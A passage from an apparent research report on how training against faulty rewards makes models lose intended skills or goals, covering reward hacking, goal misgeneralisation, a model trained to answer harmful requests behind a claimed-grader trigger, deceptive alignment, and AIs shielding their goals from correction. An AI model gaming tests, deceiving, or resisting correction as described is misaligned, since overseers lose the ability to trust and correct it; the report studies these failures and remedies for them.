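A network can also replace one working solution with another. Transformers, the networks behind language models, can learn a new task from examples in their input without changing their parameters, which is called in-context learning. In *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers on sequences of labelled handwritten characters, each ending with a character that the network had to label.

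The network could solve this task in two ways. Every sequence contained labelled examples of the final character's class, so the network could copy the label from them. Each class also kept the same label throughout training, so the network could memorise the labels in its parameters. To measure in-context learning alone, the researchers randomly relabelled the classes as 0 or 1 in the test sequences, which made the memorised labels useless.

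Accuracy on this test rose and later faded, while the training loss kept falling. Earlier runs with the same settings had stopped after 500,000 steps, before accuracy peaked, and showed no decline. Copying from the context was enough to solve every training sequence, so the task did not require the network to lose this ability.

Singh and colleagues suggest that the two solutions compete for space in the vector that carries information between the network's layers. In networks with larger vectors, in-context learning reached a higher peak and declined more slowly. When the training data allowed only in-context learning, a larger vector gave no consistent benefit, which suggests that the extra space helped by reducing competition. Adding layers had no consistent effect.

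Competition for space does not explain why the model ends up relying on memorised labels. The researchers suggest that memorised labels allow a slightly lower loss because a transformer can never match characters in its context perfectly, but they left testing this to later work.

In *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025) looked inside a smaller, two-layer transformer and found that its final strategy was a hybrid. The network had memorised which label went with each character, but it still found that label in the context and copied it from there.

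Swapping the two labels in the context distinguished the strategies. In-context learning then gives the label now paired with the matching character, while the hybrid gives the label from training. Both strategies were present between about 3 million and 20 million training sequences, and over that period the network's answers shifted from in-context learning to the hybrid.

Both strategies used the same second layer to copy a label to the output. In-context learning disappeared because the first layer stopped passing information from each item to the next. The researchers showed this by combining the final second layer with a first layer saved during the period of in-context learning, which brought in-context learning back. The final second layer could therefore still support the skill, and restoring the earlier first layer was enough to recover it.

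The shared layer also helps explain why in-context learning appears at all if training later replaces it. As the hybrid strategy slowly develops, it helps build the second layer, which in-context learning can use sooner. The researchers call this mix of cooperation and competition "strategy coopetition". When they used the same image of a character in the context and in the question, the hybrid lost its long-run advantage and in-context learning persisted.

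Performance on the training task stayed high throughout these experiments, so whether the networks unlearned anything depends on the true objective. They lost the ability to learn from new examples, which is a failure if the developer wanted that ability but not if the developer only wanted correct labels for familiar characters.

### Ungrokking

Some networks first memorise their training examples and only much later begin to answer new cases correctly, a change researchers call grokking. In *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023) predicted that this change could be reversed, and then produced this "ungrokking" in experiments. When they continued training a grokked network on a much smaller dataset, its accuracy on new cases fell from near perfect to poor.

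Their explanation depends on weight decay, a common addition to the loss that penalises large parameters. A network can fit its data with a general rule or by memorising, and weight decay favours whichever needs smaller parameters to give equally confident answers. The penalty for a general rule stays the same however many examples there are, while the penalty for memorising grows with each one. Suppose the rule's penalty is 500 units and memorising adds 1 unit per example. With 2,000 examples, the rule has the smaller penalty. If someone then cuts the dataset to 100 examples, memorising has the smaller penalty, and further training lowers the total loss by replacing the rule with memorised answers.

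All the labels here are correct. Ungrokking is closer to forgetting than to unlearning as defined in this report, because the researchers changed the training data. However, forgetting usually involves training on new examples, while ungrokking only requires removing old ones.

Weight decay had the opposite effect on in-context learning. In the 2023 experiments, a moderate amount stopped the decline for as long as training ran, and the researchers concluded that in-context learning needed smaller parameters than memorised labels did. Penalising large parameters therefore protects a skill only when the skill fits the data with smaller parameters than the alternative does. When the penalty was too strong, in-context learning became transient again.

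### Erased, unused, or unused only in some contexts

When a model has learned a shortcut, its true score can fall for three reasons. Training may have erased the skill from the model's parameters. The model may still have the skill but not use it. Or it may still use the skill except in certain contexts, such as tasks where it can see an editable test file. Several tests can help distinguish these cases.

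| Test | If the skill is erased | If the model has it but does not use it | If only some contexts have changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train a probe, a simple classifier that reads the right answer from the model's internal activity | The probe does no better than on a model that never had the skill | The probe does better than that | The probe does better than that |
| Retrain on the true reward | Takes about as long as the first time | Much faster | Much faster, and unnecessary elsewhere |
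| Change the prompt | No effect | May bring the skill back | Brings it back if the new prompt counts as a different context |
| Give the model tasks without the shortcut | The model fails | The model may fail at first | The model succeeds if it treats these tasks as different |

The competition model of shortcuts described earlier gives a rough idea of how much faster retraining should be. In that example, the shortcut reached a 92% share after 40 units of training, while honest attempts had become 90% reliable. If the developers then close the loophole, the shortcut earns nothing and its log-odds fall by 0.9 per unit, so honest attempts return to a 50% share in about 3 units. If disuse had reduced their reliability to its starting level of 30%, the same recovery would take up to 8 units. Most honest attempts would also still fail, so their success rate is better evidence of what was lost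 than the speed of their return.

Each test can also mislead. A probe may find the right answer in a model that cannot act on it. Fast retraining may only mean that the skill is easy to learn, so researchers should retrain the base policy on the same data for comparison. Slow retraining, like the failed recoveries that Wolf and colleagues saw, does not prove the ability is gone, because reinforcement learning has nothing to reward if the policy never produces good answers, even if the ability remains.

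The easiest way to test whether a skill survived training is to change the prompt. If a new instruction brings the skill back, training did not erase it. If the skill does not return, the model may have lost it or may be failing to follow the instruction.

Of the earlier experiments, the one with Alice and Bob most clearly shows a change limited to some contexts, because the model could still answer the same questions under the other label. The fall in Countdown-Code is compatible with all three explanations. The transformer that kept its second layer and changed its first shows that a network can also lose part of a skill and keep the rest.

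### A model trained against its own rules

*It's Just a Small Weapon* (Khursheed, Morris and Roger, November 2026) reports on models that had learned a set of rules and were then rewarded for breaking them. The researchers first trained OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b to follow a written constitution with five rules. Three were to avoid harm, to be honest and never to game an evaluation. The other two were harmless preferences, for certain cheeses and for America, which the researchers added because they are easy to measure.

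In one experiment, researchers then trained the models by reinforcement learning on coding tasks with loopholes. They measured hacking with altered versions of two benchmarks, LiveCodeBench and SWE-bench, in which the tests contradict the task and only cheating can pass them. On the altered LiveCodeBench, the hacking rate of gpt-oss-20b without the character training rose from 3% to 38%. The models with the constitution also learned to hack.

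The models also attempted the original tasks, which a correct solution can pass. After training that rewarded hacking, they solved more of these tasks from LiveCodeBench but fewer from SWE-bench. Rewarding shortcuts therefore did not make the models worse at every kind of coding task. The training probably also taught useful skills, because it included competitive programming and bug fixing, and because many steps toward a hack, such as reading files and running tests, are also part of honest work.

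The fall on SWE-bench is harder to interpret, because the models may have become worse at repairing software or may have kept looking for shortcuts in tasks where an honest attempt would have worked. Success on the original tasks is not perfect evidence of honest work either, since a model that reads the tests can write code for those cases. The fall also depended on what else was in the training. When the researchers mixed in questions graded against the constitution, one model's score rose from 49% to 57%. All the measurements are of behaviour, so they cannot establish what changed inside the models.

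A second experiment rewarded the models for answering harmful requests, but only when the requests were written as mathematics problems. Without the character training, gpt-oss-20b's rate of harmful answers to these requests rose from 8% to 82% in 60 steps, though it still refused almost all of the same requests in plain language. The model could still recognise and refuse harmful requests, but it had mostly stopped doing so when they were written as mathematics problems.

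The models trained on the constitution learned this behaviour more slowly, but after 120 steps they gave harmful answers about as often. They had retained their rules. Before 92% of their harmful answers, they reasoned in writing that the rules did not cover the request, for example because a home-made knife was "just a small weapon", compared with 34% for gpt-oss-20b.

Reminders brought back few of the refusals. Putting the constitution in the instructions lowered the rate of harmful answers in all 12 trained models tested. Beginning the model's reasoning with a sentence about checking the request against the constitution lowered the rate in 11, compared with a neutral opening. But most of the effect of the training remained. The models' reasoning shows that training had not erased their knowledge of the rules, although the failed reminders alone would suggest that it had.

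Refusals also came back during one run without any change to the training. The signal for harmful answers was an opening paragraph in which the user claimed to be one of the model's graders. Partway through the run, the model began answering up to a third of harmful requests even without that paragraph. The training penalised such answers, and by the end the model answered less than 1% of harmful requests without the paragraph and 96% with it. Measuring only midway would have suggested a much broader loss of refusals than measuring at the end.

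Parts of the character survived the training that opposed it. After both had learned to hack in code, the models with the constitution still hacked about half as often as gpt-oss-20b on a set of short, mostly non-coding tasks that invite gaming. They also mostly kept their preference for the listed cheeses.

The preference for America often weakened, even when the later training did not oppose it. Before that training, the models almost always chose the American option. After ordinary training on bug fixing, one model chose it 59.5% of the time and another 77.0%. In Imai and colleagues' network, too, a learned trait weakened although no one had rewarded its opposite. The cheese preference weakened much less under similar training, so disuse alone does not explain which traits a model loses.

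## How this differs from goal misgeneralisation and reward misspecification

Reward misspecification is a fault in the training signal, goal misgeneralisation is a failure in new situations, and unlearning is a change in behaviour during training. Knowing whether the training signal was wrong, and whether the model learned the true goal before departing from it, helps to tell the three apart.

| | The model learned the true goal first | The model never learned it |
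|---|---|---|
| Wrong signal | Unlearning: a coding model's true pass rate peaks at 49% and falls to 12% while its proxy pass rate climbs | Reward hacking from the start: a model earns high scores for its reasoning but almost never gives a correct answer |
| Correct signal | Forgetting: a network loses its ability to answer new cases after researchers shrink its dataset | Goal misgeneralisation, in the usual case: a game agent runs to where the coin used to be |

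The same model can have more than one of these problems. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) points out that developers can specify a goal imperfectly, and the model can then generalise badly from it.

### A correct reward and an unintended goal

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) reported the first experimental demonstrations of goal misgeneralisation. In one, an agent played CoinRun, a video game with randomly generated levels. The agent starts on the left and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, which earns it 10 points. During training, the coin was always at the right end of the level. When the researchers put the coin in random places, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end. It still handled the obstacles well, so it had kept its skills but was using them for the wrong goal.

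The reward was correct, because only the coin earned points. But running to the right always reached the coin in training, so the reward did not favour either goal. Placing the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels greatly improved the agent's behaviour, and more variety helped further.

A success rate in new situations can be hard to interpret without a baseline, because an agent that ignores the coin will sometimes run into it. In a later replication, *CoinRun* (2023), the trained agent got the coin in 59.13% of the randomised levels, and a baseline agent got it in 55.50%. The difference may only mean that the trained agent was better at avoiding monsters and lava.

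It can also be hard to say which goal an agent has learned. Langosco and colleagues made the wall at the end of the level passable, and the agent ran through the wall all 114 times it got there. But the part of the network that estimates future reward gave its highest estimates just before the wall, where the coin had usually been. Two parts of the agent had therefore learned different substitutes for the coin.

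Langosco and colleagues note that an agent that exploits a misspecified reward scores highly on it, while an agent with a misgeneralised goal scores poorly on the reward it was trained with. Developers can therefore tell the two failures apart by applying the original reward function in the new situation. The CoinRun agent would score badly, but a coding model that tampers with its tests would still pass them.

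Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, extend the idea beyond reinforcement learning. They describe the feedback in these cases as correct but underspecified, since more than one goal fits it. Their definition also requires the model to be capable of the intended task in the new situation, which excludes models that simply break down. A model counts as capable if a little tuning or prompting would get it to do the task much sooner than training from scratch would.

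In one example of goal misgeneralisation, an agent earned rewards for visiting coloured spheres in the right order and penalties for mistakes. During training, a partner often showed it the way. When researchers swapped in a partner that always visited the spheres in a wrong order, the agent kept following it and did far worse than if it had moved at random. The agent could observe its own penalties, so it had the information to change course. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) also found signs of intact skill in agents trained to find cheese in a maze. When the cheese was not in its usual corner, agents that did worse at finding it tended to do better at reaching the corner.

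In these examples, performance need not fall during training, because the intended and unintended goals earn the same reward there. Langosco and colleagues tested their agents after training, so their results don't show whether an earlier version of the CoinRun agent pursued the coin more strongly.

In one of Shah and colleagues' experiments, the agent's reward does rise and then fall even though the reward function is correct. The agent earned points for chopping down trees, which grew back faster when more were left standing. At first it rarely chopped any. Its reward rose as it became more skilled, but it then cut down nearly every tree and earned almost nothing for a long time. It eventually learned to leave trees alone when six or fewer remained, and its reward recovered.

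This was not unlearning, because the reward that fell was the one the agent was trained on. Until the peak, chopping faster had always earned more reward, so the agent's experience was consistent with both "chop sustainably" and "chop as fast as possible". Its success then created a situation where the two goals led to different actions. A developer would have noticed this collapse in the ordinary training curve, whereas unlearning is visible only in a separate score for the true goal.

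Outside simple games, it can be unclear whether the training signal was correct. Shah and colleagues discuss InstructGPT, a language model that OpenAI trained to be helpful, truthful and harmless. It gave detailed advice on shoplifting. If its training included few harmful questions, it may have wrongly generalised from giving informative answers to harmless ones. But its labellers had instructions to put helpfulness first, so they may have preferred such answers, in which case the signal was wrong. Shah and colleagues could not tell which explanation was right.

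### A wrong reward and more capable agents

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) built nine faulty proxies for four simulated tasks: traffic control, pandemic policy, diabetes care and the Atari game Riverraid. As they made the agents' networks larger, the proxy reward generally rose and the true reward often fell. The true reward dropped with five of the nine proxies, abruptly with four of them.

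One of the nine was the traffic proxy described earlier, which rewarded average speed instead of short journeys. Smaller networks let a car merge onto the motorway, but larger ones blocked it. Pan and colleagues call these abrupt changes in behaviour phase transitions, and warn that extrapolating from smaller models would not predict them.

However, most of these results compare separately trained agents, so they do not show that any one agent got worse during training. Suppose a small agent ends training with a true score of 50 and a large one with 30. The large agent may have reached 60 and then declined, or it may have climbed to 30 and never scored higher. Only the first case is unlearning, and stopping earlier would have helped only in that case. An abrupt drop between two network sizes also doesn't show how quickly either agent changed during training.

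Pan and colleagues varied the length of training in one experiment. The true reward in Riverraid favoured staying alive and moving smoothly, while the proxy gave too little weight to smoothness. Both rewards rose at first, then the true reward fell while the proxy kept improving. This proxy appears to be the same type as one of the four that caused no drop in true reward as networks grew. If so, comparing networks of different sizes missed a decline that longer training revealed.

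They also measured the correlation between the proxy and true rewards across 30 episodes at two checkpoints, one from the first 1% of training and one with the highest proxy reward. The correlation was lower at the later checkpoint but still high in most cases, even where the true reward had fallen. This can happen because some episodes go better than others whatever the agent does, which raises the correlation, as with easy and hard prompts.

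*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) examines when a proxy is safe to optimise. It defines a proxy as hackable if there is any pair of policies that the proxy and the true reward rank in opposite orders. An unhackable proxy can score two policies equally when the true reward does not, but it never reverses their order.

Their example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. Each clean room is worth 1 point of true reward, but the proxy counts only the attic and the bedroom. If the robot either always or never cleans a given room, this proxy is unhackable, because cleaning more of the rooms it counts adds at least 1 point of true reward, and neglecting the kitchen loses at most 1.

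The proxy becomes hackable once the robot can act at random. A robot that always cleans only the kitchen has a proxy score of 0 and a true score of 1. A robot that cleans only the attic 60% of the time, and otherwise cleans nothing, scores 0.6 on both. Moving from the first policy to the second raises the proxy score and lowers the true score.

Skalse and colleagues prove that hackable proxies are almost unavoidable. If every randomised policy is possible, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards treats all policies as equally good. Considering only policies that score well on the proxy, or that are nearly free of randomness, does not change this result. However, for any finite set of policies with at least two that behave differently, some useful unhackable proxy exists. Language models normally give many outputs some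 probability, so the first result is more relevant to them.

The theorem shows that a harmful change is possible, but not that training will make it. Skalse and colleagues stress that a hackable proxy is far from certain to lead to hacking. Their definition even counts good behaviours that the agent would never discover, such as a dishwashing robot solving climate change. They are more worried about simple behaviours that have low proxy reward and high true reward. These could appear early in training and lead developers to trust the proxy, and the model would then unlearn them if further optimisation replaced them.

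### Which goal the model learns first

Whether a model ever has a true goal to lose depends partly on which goal is easier to learn. Suppose a classifier can use two clues, one that follows the true rule and one that follows a shortcut. Neither influences its answers at first, and under the same pull from the training examples, the easier clue gains influence four times as fast. The table shows how the classifier handles cases where the clues disagree.

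| | Clues always agree in training | Clues disagree in 10% of examples, and the labels follow the true rule | Clues disagree in 10% of examples, and the labels follow the shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|
| True rule is easier | Right throughout | Right throughout | Right at first, then wrong |
| Shortcut is easier | Wrong throughout | Wrong at first, then right | Wrong throughout |

If the true rule is easier to learn but the labels follow the shortcut, the classifier first learns the true rule and then unlearns it. Under gradient descent on logistic loss, its probability of giving the right answer where the two disagree starts at 50%, rises to about 67%, falls back to 50% at a training time of about 9, and then heads towards zero. The training loss falls throughout.

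If the shortcut is easier and the labels are correct, the curve is mirrored. The probability drops to about 33%, returns to 50% at the same time as before, and then approaches 100%. More training therefore eventually helps when the labels are correct and the examples distinguish the two rules, but it harms the model when the labels are wrong. If the clues always agree, as in the original CoinRun training, the model learns the easier one and further training never corrects this.

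*Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) gives a condition for which clue leads early in training. It calls the true clue the core feature and the shortcut the spurious feature. In its simplified network, the network learns the spurious feature faster at first if

βˢ(2α − 1) > βᶜ,

where βˢ and βᶜ are the strengths of the spurious and core features, and α is the share of examples in which they agree. If they agree in 95% of examples, the spurious feature leads whenever it is more than about 1.1 times as strong as the core feature.

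Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024), in *Complexity Matters*, tracked a network's use of a core feature and a spurious feature throughout training. The inputs were strings of +1s and −1s. In one task, the core feature was the product of ten entries and always determined the label. The spurious feature was the product of four other entries and agreed with the core feature in 90% of examples. To see which feature the network was using, the researchers tested it on strings where the two agreed only half the time.

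Spurious features that were simpler or agreed with the label more often slowed the learning of the core feature. But with unlimited new examples, the network eventually learned the core feature perfectly, even when the spurious feature agreed with it 99% of the time. With limited data, the delay led to worse performance. The network also kept the spurious feature after learning the core one, using largely separate groups of neurons for each.

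It isn't always clear which feature came first. In another task, the features had simpler parts that the network could learn one by one, and it learned the core and spurious features at the same time. Some methods for removing shortcuts assume that a network learns the shortcuts in a separate early phase. Qiu and colleagues show that these methods can fail completely when the phases overlap.

For agents, Langosco and colleagues expect an unintended goal to be easier to learn if it uses simpler features or gives more frequent opportunities for success. One of their agents earned rewards for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. Chests were plentiful in training, so collecting keys was a good strategy. When keys were plentiful instead, the agent went out of its way to collect all of them before opening the last chest, although half were useless.

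Which feature is easier also depends on the setting. Langosco and colleagues trained another agent to reach a yellow line, then made it choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time, so colour mattered more than shape. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) found that shape usually mattered more than colour in a different maze.

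Brown and Young mainly studied what happens to an early goal when the reward changes. They trained 12 agents to find one type of coloured shape in a maze, then trained copies of them on a second goal, for 108 agents in all. They then had each agent choose between two objects, in 276 different pairings. Agents still valued features of the first goal after training on the second. If the goals shared a feature, agents valued it more, and the new feature much less, than they otherwise would have.

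They explain this with a simple model, in which an object's value is the sum of the values of its features. Training on a goal raises the values of its features until the total reaches a fixed level. Suppose that level is 1 and all features are equally easy to learn. An agent trained to find a red cross ends up with a value of 0.5 for red and 0.5 for the cross shape. If it then trains on a red ring, the ring is already worth 0.5 because it is red. Training splits the missing 0.5 equally between red and the ring shape, which raises them to 0.75 and 0.25.

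| Object | Value after training on the red cross | Value after further training on the red ring |
|---|---|---|
| Red cross | 1.00 | 1.25 |
| Red ring | 0.50 | 1.00 |

In this example the agent would still prefer the red cross, although its most recent training rewarded only the red ring. Training in the opposite order would reverse the preference. The agent keeps the old goal because nothing in the second stage penalises it. A model unlearns its true goal only if training favours something else over that goal, or at least penalises keeping it.

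The order of the two goals had a real but fairly small effect in these experiments. A version of the model that ignored order predicted the agents' choices almost as well. Brown and Young also trained each agent only once and used a single type of network, so other systems might depend more or less on order.

### Updating desires too little or too much

In *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*, Byrnes (2025) attributes goal misgeneralisation to updating an AI's desires too little and reward hacking to updating them too much. He considers a hypothetical "brain-like" artificial general intelligence (AGI). One of its learning algorithms would build knowledge of the world, and another would use rewards to adjust what the AGI wants, which Byrnes calls sculpting.

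With too little sculpting, the AGI keeps desires that further rewards would have corrected, as in goal misgeneralisation. With too much, its desires fit the reward function so closely that it exploits the function's mistakes. For instance, if the reward included human approval, the AGI might threaten people to get it.

Byrnes denies that this problem is like overfitting, which developers can prevent by stopping the updates at the right moment. In the usual account, stopping early prevents overfitting because the true pattern is simple and the model learns it before it starts to fit noise. But Byrnes sees no guarantee that the goal people want is simpler than the ones they don't want, so stopping early may not work here.

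Byrnes's example compares "don't be misleading" with "don't get caught being misleading". Both require an AI to understand what another person believes, so honesty isn't obviously simpler. He expects the AI to learn the second goal first, because being caught has an immediate effect, such as annoying the other person. The AI would then have a bad goal from the first update, so no early checkpoint would have a good one.

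In the table of clues, Byrnes describes the case where the labels follow the shortcut and the shortcut is easier. A rise in good behaviour doesn't show that the model has the intended goal, so the many experiments in which the true score rises first need not count against him. An AI that only wants to avoid being caught might also become more honest at first, because it is too unskilled to get away with lying, and then less honest once it became good at deception. Cotra argues that a drive to help could give way once a model understands its raters' mistakes, which would produce much the same curve. To tell the two explanations apart, researchers would need to test early checkpoints in situations where the model believes that nobody could catch it.

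Byrnes prefers to block only certain updates, but he admits that this has risks and does not claim to have a solution. The AI's final desires could depend on which desires happened to form first. They might also rest on vague concepts, such as human flourishing, that the AI would apply to new situations in ways people would reject.

### Whether an early goal can protect itself

A true goal that forms early might survive a faulty reward if the agent avoids experiences that would change it. Byrnes compares this to his own decision never to smoke, which he made to avoid becoming addicted. An AI that understood its training might stay away from situations in which reward would give it new desires, which Byrnes calls "deliberate incomplete exploration". This would be good if the AI already had the desires its developers wanted, but bad if it was protecting a misgeneralised goal from correction.

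Byrnes thinks AGIs will want to protect their desires by default. An agent that wants something to be true of the distant future has a reason to keep wanting it, because the agent is less likely to bring it about if that desire changes. He does not consider this inevitable, since an agent may have other desires that lead it to accept change. For example, people often welcome changes in their own values as they get older.

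A related debate concerns deceptive alignment, in which a model with a different goal behaves well in training so that it can pursue that goal later. In a forum post, *Order Matters for Deceptive Alignment* (2023), David Wheaton argued that its likelihood depends on what the model develops first. If the model understands the intended goal before it has strong goals of its own, training can direct it towards the intended goal. The danger is that it commits to a different goal first and then learns enough about its training to hide this. In a longer essay, *Deceptive Alignment is <1% Likely by Default*, Wheaton argues that the dangerous orders are unlikely.

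One commenter on the forum post described how a model might lose a good goal it learned early. As its understanding of the world improves, the model could work out how to earn high reward in training as a means to almost any long-term goal. Many other goals would then score at least as well as the original, and training might push the model towards one of them.

Wheaton replied that the model would not need to change goals, because if seeking reward were useful for its original goal, it could seek reward while keeping that goal. Another commenter argued that training tends to strengthen a model's existing goal, because that goal determines which actions the model takes and so which actions can earn reward. An agent that has always earned reward by eating apples will keep looking for apples, and the rewards will strengthen that habit. Once the agent understood its training, it could also choose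 actions that preserve its goal.

The reply about apples is strongest when the reward is accurate, because pursuing the goal then earns as much reward as any alternative. With a faulty reward, an occasional shortcut can earn more, and training will strengthen it if the agent tries it often enough. Another participant made the similar point that human raters' mistakes might teach the model to seek good ratings. Wheaton treats models that seek reward directly as a separate problem, so an argument that deceptive alignment is unlikely does not show that a true goal will survive a faulty reward.

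The experiments described earlier suggest that early goals only weakly resist later training in current models. In Prime Intellect's experiment, even very rare behaviours could spread, so an agent would have to avoid a shortcut almost completely to keep training from reinforcing it. In Khursheed and colleagues' models, the written constitution slowed some of the training that opposed it but did not stop that training. These results do not rule out stronger resistance in models that understand their training better and deliberately avoid certain experiences.

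## Remedies, and what they show about the cause

A remedy that changes only one part of training also tests what causes the decline. For example, if a penalty on distance from the base policy prevents the decline, that distance probably contributed to it. Early stopping is less informative because it helps whenever an earlier checkpoint was better, whatever the cause.

### Stopping early

Karwowski and colleagues derive a stopping rule from their geometric picture. Suppose a developer knows that the angle between the proxy and the true reward is at most θ. Training should stop as soon as

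(gain in proxy reward) / (distance moved) < sin θ × ‖proxy‖,

where the distance is between the two policies' lists of frequencies, and ‖proxy‖ is the steepest possible gain per unit of distance. They prove that below this threshold, some true reward within the angle θ would fall if training continued, and above it none would. If the proxy's gain per unit of distance never increases along the path, the rule also picks the point with the best worst-case true reward.

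In the checking and flattery example, the angle is about 53 degrees and ‖proxy‖ is 2.24, so the threshold is 1.79. The proxy gains 2.24 per unit of distance at first but only 1 along the edge, which is below the threshold, so the rule stops training at the corner, where the true reward peaks at 1.25. If the developer wrongly believed that the angle was at most 20 degrees, the threshold would be 0.76, and training would continue until the true reward had dropped to 1.

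The rule prevented the drop in every experiment, but it lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment. It has to stop if even one possible true reward would fall, even if most others might still be rising. The researchers knew the correct angle because they had built both rewards. In practice, a developer would have to estimate it from how the proxy was learned or from some costly true scores. The rule's success is weak evidence that boundaries cause the decline, since its guarantee would hold for any path between policies.

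Developers can instead watch an outside measure of quality. *EvalStop* (2026) ends a run after several consecutive declines in a downstream evaluation and keeps the best checkpoint. In simulation, the method wrongly stopped 1.5% of healthy runs. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) stops training when a detector flags reward hacking. With a standard reward model, this gave better results than a KL penalty.

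### What a KL penalty does

In Gao and colleagues' experiments, a KL penalty acted much like early stopping, but it can also preserve mistakes that training would otherwise remove. Under π_β, two outputs with the same proxy score keep their probability ratio from the base policy, because the factor exp(βs) is the same for both. Li, Pandey and Chen (2026), in *Wrong the Same Way*, point out that hacks should then make up the same share of accepted answers to each prompt as they did before training. In Countdown-Code, hacks and correct solutions earned the same reward, yet hacking rose from almost zero to over 80%, so training there must have departed from the ideal π_β.

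Li and colleagues trace such departures to parameters shared across prompts. If a verifier accepts a wrong answer on most prompts, rewarding that answer on one prompt makes the model more likely to give it on others, but if the verifier accepts it on only a few, training on the other prompts makes it less likely. They tested this with a very small transformer that learned single-digit multiplication, using a verifier that accepted one wrong answer to each problem.

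When each problem had a different accepted wrong answer, ordinary training cut hacks from about 13% of rewarded answers to 2.5%. A strong KL penalty returned hacks to their starting share and lowered accuracy from 97.8% to 82.1%. When all the problems shared the same accepted wrong answer, GRPO made hacks far more common. Giving each problem its own copy of the network removed the difference between the two cases, which is good evidence that sharing a network caused it. However, the network had only about 100,000 parameters, and the researchers had planted the wrong answers in its earlier training.

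*Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) objects that a KL limit leaves the faulty reward in place and only shrinks the set of policies that training can choose from. It adds that some recent large-scale training works without a KL penalty. As described earlier, such a penalty also gives little protection against heavy-tailed errors, and the right KL budget depends on the amount of preference data.

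### Penalising unfamiliar states

Laidlaw and colleagues replace the KL penalty with one based on chi-squared divergence, which they apply to how often a policy visits each state and takes each action there:

χ² = Σ μ(s, a)² / μ₀(s, a) − 1,

where μ and μ₀ are the visit frequencies of the trained and base policies, and s and a are a state and an action. KL divergence grows with the logarithm of the ratio between the two frequencies, while chi-squared grows with the ratio itself. It therefore penalises behaviour that the base policy hardly ever produced much more heavily.

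If the proxy and the true reward have a correlation of r under the base policy, and the trained policy does nothing that the base policy never does, they prove that

(gain in true reward) / σ_R ≥ (1/r) × [(gain in proxy) / σ_s − √((1 − r²) χ²)].

Both gains are relative to the base policy, and σ_R and σ_s are the standard deviations of the true reward and the proxy under that policy. The table shows this bound for the earlier example, in which a model can fail, solve the task or take a shortcut.

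| β | KL divergence | Chi-squared divergence | Guaranteed change in true score | Actual change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.15 | 0.34 | +0.18 | +0.22 |
| 2.05 | 0.61 | 2.4 | +0.29 | +0.33 |
| 3 | 1.3 | 10.5 | +0.23 | +0.24 |
| 5 | 3.3 | 61.6 | −0.18 | −0.18 |

The guarantee rises and falls with the true score, so a developer who maximised it would stop near the true score's peak without seeing that score during training. The guarantee is unusually tight here because there are only three behaviours. It also requires knowing r, which a developer could estimate only from true scores on the base policy's behaviour. If that sample didn't include the shortcut, the estimate would be too high and the penalty too weak.

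In practice, they train a second network to tell the two policies' behaviour apart and use its output to estimate the divergence. The table gives the median true reward over five runs.

| Environment | Base policy | Proxy alone | KL penalty on actions | Chi-squared penalty on visits | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
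| Pandemic policy | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Diabetes care (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | Not run |
| Gridworld | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

The diabetes result is the most informative about the cause. A penalty on actions prevented the collapse but gave no improvement over the base policy, while a penalty on visits recovered most of the possible gain. This supports the earlier explanation that small changes in each insulin dose led patients into states where the proxy was misleading. For a language model that gives a single response, the two penalties are the same, and chi-squared was only slightly better than KL. These figures use the best penalty weight for each method, which nobody could identify without the true reward.

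In *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026) consider the guarantee against the worst possible reward to be weak. They train against the worst true reward that has the assumed correlation with the proxy. The resulting penalty subtracts from χ² the part that any policy must incur to raise the proxy. They report better worst-case returns in five environments than Laidlaw and colleagues' method achieves, but they too must assume a value for r.

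### Combining several reward models

An ensemble is a group of models whose outputs are combined. Coste and colleagues trained five reward models on the same comparisons, with different random seeds, and compared three ways of combining their scores:

- the mean
- the lowest score
- the mean minus a penalty for disagreement (the variance of the scores times a constant)

Suppose the five models score one answer 1.0, 1.1, 0.9, 1.0 and 1.0, and another 5.0, 0.3, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.1. The second answer has the higher mean, 1.2 against 1.0, because one model badly overrates it. The other two methods rank the first answer higher.

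With best-of-n sampling, neither of these two cautious methods led to overoptimisation, even with 12,500 samples per prompt. Using the mean did lead to overoptimisation when a quarter of the preference labels were wrong. In reinforcement learning, the cautious methods reduced overoptimisation but eliminated it only when the researchers added a small KL penalty. With a single reward model, eliminating it required a penalty 20 times larger, which noticeably lowered the gold score.

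Changing only the random seed changes which answers a reward model overrates, so some of the decline must come from errors specific to one model. The decline that remained in reinforcement learning probably came from errors that all five models shared. An ensemble cannot detect these errors because its members' scores agree. The models all learned from the same comparisons, so they are likely to share any mistake those comparisons cause.

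### Correcting the proxy where it matters

If rare, overrated outputs cause the decline, corrections to the proxy should help most when they cover those outputs. Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues tested this in *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026). In their setup, a developer can afford true scores for only a few outputs and uses them to correct a cheap judge before training starts. Outputs from the base policy seldom include the rare ones that the judge overrates, even though they are the obvious ones to score.

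Their alternative, envelope sampling, considers every policy that training might produce if the true reward is fairly close to the judge's. It samples each output in proportion to the highest probability that any of these policies gives it:

ρ*(y) ∝ max over f of π_f(y),

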